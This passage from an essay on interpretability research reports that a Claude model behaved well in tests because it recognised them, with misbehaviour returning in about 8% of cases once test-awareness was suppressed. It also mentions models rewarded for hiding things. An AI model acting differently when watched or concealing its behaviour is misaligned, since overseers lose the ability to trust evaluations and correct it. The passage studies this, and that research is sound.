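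Its main example of the alternative came from Anthropic. In tests of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test, then subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. This didn't require a full account of the model. But the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it had no suspicion at all, which is the number ARC's estimator would aim to supply.

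Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Gao also expects that knowledge of why a safety method works will last longer as models change.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team later explained behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this in new models it had trained to be sparse, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models contain circuits that simple. Gao also concedes that every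 existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of.

One reader objected that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. This is a good argument against complete human understanding, and it's also why ARC has an algorithm handle the detail. Another reader supported Gao by arguing, as ARC does, that training a model against a partial method rewards the model for hiding things.

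In the discussion of DeepMind's post, a critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that serious risks can be greatly reduced without a complete theory.

Events since then have supported both sides. The neuron results make large models look more legible than DeepMind's team expected, and the simulation test by Tigges and colleagues is a limited version of one that Gao had asked for. But Anthropic's team moved closer to DeepMind's position during the same year. Lindsey explains that the team has work that can't wait for a complete account, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and their misbehaviour has needed investigating. This decision about priorities shows that full understanding isn't close, but it is weak evidence about whether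 it's possible.

### AI agents as researchers

In 2023, studying every neuron in a big model would have taken a large team many years. Agents have changed this by running experiments and writing the descriptions, as in the work of Tigges and colleagues. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the output. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped auditors find hidden behaviours, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

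The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. If an agent needed ten minutes to describe each one, a thousand agents could describe them all in just over nine days. Spending ten minutes on each of the 41 billion pairs involved in a single word would take the same agents almost 800 years. Agents could therefore feasibly catalogue all the parts, but explaining how the parts interact still requires a method that doesn't go through the combinations one at a time.

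Another program can test the agents' descriptions by simulation, so developers don't have to trust them. But a description that is wrong only when a rare cue appears would pass a test on sampled text.
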